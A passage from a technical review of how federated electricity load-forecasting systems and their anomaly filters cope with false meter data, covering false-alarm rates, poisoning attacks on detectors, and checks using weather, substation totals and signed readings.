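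The Shenzhen charging record includes the Lunar New Year holiday, when many residents are away. If the researchers split the record by date, the test period began on 23 January 2023, the day after the New Year. They did not report false alarms by date, so the holiday's effect on the filter is unknown. None of the federated filter experiments measured false alarms during a heat wave, a winter storm or the 2020 lockdowns.

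Suppose a town's load is 100 MW at 25 °C and rises by 4 MW per degree, reaching 140 MW at 35 °C. The load is near this peak for 175 hours a year, or 2% of the time, and the filter wrongly replaces those readings with 120 MW. A forecaster trained on the filtered record would predict about 120 MW for the next 35 °C day, which is 20 MW, or 14% of the true load, too low at a time when spare generating capacity is likely to be scarce.

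This adds only 0.4 MW to the mean absolute error over the year. RMSE is more sensitive and would rise from 4 MW to about 4.9 MW if forecasts for the hottest hours had previously been as accurate as those for other hours. A filter that also runs over the test period would hide this loss of accuracy. Researchers therefore need to score the hours of highest demand separately, using unfiltered readings.

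One remedy is to compare each reading with the load expected for the weather. A load of 140 MW is normal at 35 °C in this town but suspicious at 25 °C. The comparison requires some hot days in the reference data. Agah and colleagues note that an attacker can falsify temperature readings too, so the temperatures must come from an independent source such as a national weather service.

When offices closed in 2020, comparing neighbouring meters could have helped explain changes in demand that weather would not have, because many customers changed their habits at the same time. A 30% rise in one client's load probably has a shared cause if the median client's load rises by 28%, but it needs a closer look if the median rises by only 1%. Clients could exchange these percentage changes without sharing their full load curves, although even a daily percentage reveals something about a household.

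A filter can also adjust suspect readings by degrees instead of replacing them outright. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a regression method that leaves a reading alone if its distance r from the fitted value is no more than √δ. Beyond that, the method replaces the reading with

fitted value + δ / r

If the fitted value is 120 MW and √δ is 10 MW, a reading of 132 MW becomes 128.3 MW and a reading of 220 MW becomes 121 MW. The filter makes only small adjustments to slightly unusual readings, which are the most likely to be true. But it still reduces a true peak of 140 MW to 125 MW, removing 15 of the 20 MW above the fitted value.

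In simulations, the method generally withstood a larger share of outliers than the other robust regressions tested. It doesn't stop a persistent bias, because errors smaller than √δ keep their full influence.

### Twenty-five flags for every false reading

The experiments used far more false data than a utility would normally expect. If 100 of 100,000 readings are false, a filter with a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 1.2%, close to the Shenzhen figures, catches 50 of them. It also wrongly flags about 1,199 of the 99,900 true readings, so only 4% of the flagged readings are false.

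The same filter's precision changes greatly with the share of false data:

| Share of readings that are false | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 91% |
| 1 in 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% |

The share of false readings in the first row is roughly the one implied by the Shenzhen scores, and the row's precision matches the published figure. If one reading in a thousand were false, the filter would need a false positive rate of 0.05%, a twenty-fourth of the assumed rate, to reach 50% precision. Older detectors for distribution grids also commonly raise too many false alarms, according to *Ai-enabled framework for anomaly detection in power distribution networks*.

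This effect doesn't show in some published scores. *False Data Injection Attack Detection in Edge-based Smart Metering Networks* (Uddin, Rahman and Nguyen, 2024) reports an average accuracy of 88% for a federated detector trained on a simulated transmission grid. Half of the validation data were false. The paper defines precision as the true positive rate divided by the sum of the true and false positive rates, which equals ordinary precision only when half the data are false. By this formula, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% has a precision of 90% however rare false data are. If one reading in a thousand were false, its ordinary precision would be 0.9%.

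A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Each flag multiplies the odds that a reading is false by

recall / false positive rate

which is 0.5 / 0.012, or about 42, for this filter. The odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 1 to 24. A second, independent check of the same quality would multiply them by 42 again, for a precision of 63%. But if the filter replaces a reading only when both checks flag it, recall falls to 25%.

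Checks based on the same readings are rarely independent. In Babayomi and Kim's solar experiment, adding a dropout check raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.5. The four tests in Peivand and Nosratabadi's microgrid detector all use the same measurements, so one unusual event could trigger several at once.

Another approach is to look for several flags in a row, since attacks may last for hours. Peivand and Nosratabadi simulated attacks as bursts of random duration. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur at only about 0.014% of hours. But heat waves and holidays also last for hours or days, so the false alarms they cause would come in runs too.

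Low precision doesn't necessarily harm the forecaster, because interpolation barely changes a true reading when the load is steady. Running the filter on clean data and training on the result would show how much harm it does, but Babayomi and Kim did not report this test in either of their experiments.

Nobody can say how often attacks must occur before filtering is worthwhile without knowing how much the filter changes the forecast error when there is no attack. In Shenzhen's zone 102, the filter lowered the MAE of the charging forecast by 0.43 kWh during an attack. If it raised the error by 0.02 kWh when there was no attack, it would improve the average forecast only if attackers corrupted more than 4.4% of the training periods.

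People could review the flags before anything is replaced, but only if there are few enough to check. At a false positive rate of 1.2%, a million meters read hourly would produce 288,000 false flags a day. Twenty zone-level load series would produce about six, which one person could check against the weather, the calendar and known outages. Human review is therefore practical for zones and substations, but household data would need automatic checks first.

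### Attacks on the detector

A federation can also train its anomaly detector jointly, which gives the detector more data but exposes it to the same attacks as the forecaster. Telila and colleagues tested this with about three years of hourly readings from each of 19 households in London, Ontario. Their detectors, which classified each day as normal or anomalous, were an LSTM and a transformer, a network that relates every hour of the day to every other hour.

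The researchers had no labelled examples of real anomalies. They treated all the original days as normal and created anomalies by changing one or two hourly readings, setting them to zero or raising or lowering them by 50% to 150%. A cut of more than 100% makes consumption negative, so rejecting negative readings would have caught some of these anomalies.

They then made nine of the 19 clients hostile and altered 30% of those clients' training data, about 14% of the total. For comparison, they trained central detectors on pooled data, 30% of which was altered. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean test data.

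| Attack on training data | LSTM, federated | LSTM, central | Transformer, federated | Transformer, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 95.7 | 86.7 | 96.2 |
| Random noise | 90.1 | 93.5 | 84.6 | 94.1 |
| Wrong labels | 40.7 | 42.6 | 75.7 | 62.3 |
| Optimised, one step | 36.6 | 33.1 | 65.8 | 61.3 |
| Optimised, ten steps | 23.5 | 22.4 | 33.0 | 29.2 |

Changes tailored to the detector greatly reduced its accuracy, while random noise had little effect. An attacker needs the detector's parameters to tailor the changes, and every client in a federation receives those parameters from the server. The LSTM's accuracy was 72.5% with tailored changes at 10% of clients and 49.2% with them at 20%. Weaker versions of the same attacks left its accuracy at about 89%. In a second test with 50 households, the federated LSTM's accuracy fell from 78.2% to 33.6%.

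The accuracy figures don't support the abstract's claim that federated learning is more affected than central training. Under the strongest attack, the LSTM lost 68 percentage points of accuracy when federated and 73 when trained centrally. But the central detectors had about twice the share of altered data, so federation could still make the detector more vulnerable. Only a test with equal shares would settle this.

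The exact size of the collapse in accuracy is also uncertain. The LSTM's scores without an attack imply that about 35% of the test days were anomalous. After the strongest attack, its precision was 21.4% and its recall 24.0%. On the same test days, those scores would give an accuracy of about 42% rather than the reported 23.5%. Both figures are below the 65% that a detector would achieve by never flagging anything.

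The autoencoders in the charging experiment worked on each client's own records. If each client also trains its detector separately, a malicious client can't corrupt the others' detectors, but each detector has less data to learn from. Local training doesn't stop an attacker who obtains a detector's parameters from evading it. When Telila and colleagues trained detectors on clean data and altered only the test days, the strongest attack cut the federated LSTM's accuracy to 25.6% and the central one's to 18.1%. They tested no defences, such as replacing the plain average of the detector models with a median.

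### Clients that skip the filter

A filter on the client's device can remove readings falsified at the meter or on the way to the device. An attacker who controls the device can switch the filter off. Filters on honest clients' devices would not help then, because those clients have no false readings to remove.

The server could also screen the clients' models to catch what local filters cannot. Researchers could test combinations of local and server-side screening using the attacks and defences in FedGridShield, an open-source framework from Zhang and colleagues.

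A substation meter provides a check from outside the client. The customers' readings plus line losses should add up to what the substation supplied. If every home's readings are 8% too high, they are still consistent with one another, but their total doesn't match the substation's measurement. This check can miss false readings from a single home, even if they stand out from the other homes' readings. If one of 200 homes with an average load of 1 kW reports an extra 1 kW, the total changes by only 0.5%, which could be less than the uncertainty about losses.

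Errors can also cancel out in the total. *Joint Sensor Deployment and Physics-Informed Graph Transformer for Smart Grid Attack Detection* (2026) describes "load redistribution" attacks, in which the false changes at different points on the grid add up to zero. If three homes use 2, 3 and 5 kW but report 2.4, 3.3 and 4.3 kW, the total is still 10 kW, even though the first reading is 20% too high. Comparing each home with its neighbours and its own past may reveal such changes, but only if they are large enough to stand out.

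A substation check can keep each home's readings private if clients add secret numbers that cancel in the sum, as in the earlier example with model parameters. The operator then learns only the total load. A compromised device could still send its true readings for this check and train on false ones, so the check shows whether the reported readings are plausible, but not whether the client trained on them.

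Digital signatures can also fail when a meter or client is compromised. A meter can use a secret key to attach a code to each reading, and any later change to the reading makes the code invalid. This protects readings on the network and in a database, but a compromised meter can sign false readings. The server in a federation doesn't see the readings, so the client has to check the signatures, and a compromised client can skip the check. Preventing this would require proof that the client trained on the signed readings, for example from protected hardware that runs both the check and the training.

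No one is known to have tested weather comparisons, neighbouring meters, substation totals, signed readings or human review as defences in federated load forecasting. Researchers have tested the other two approaches in the table, but only one of them in a federation.

| Check | Most useful against | Main weakness | Tested in federated forecasting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Load that doesn't fit the temperature | Changes unrelated to weather | No known test |
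| Neighbouring meters | Errors at one client | The same error at every client | No known test |
| Substation total | The same error at many clients | Errors that cancel, or affect one home | No known test |
| Signed readings | Changes made after the meter | A compromised meter or client | No known test |
| Human review | Unusual events at a few large sites | Too many flags from household meters | No known test |
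| Less weight for suspect readings | Large, scattered errors | Small, persistent bias | No, only in central load forecasting |
| Less weight for clients with high validation loss | Optimised noise at one client | Backdoors and falsely reported losses | Yes, with Australian households |
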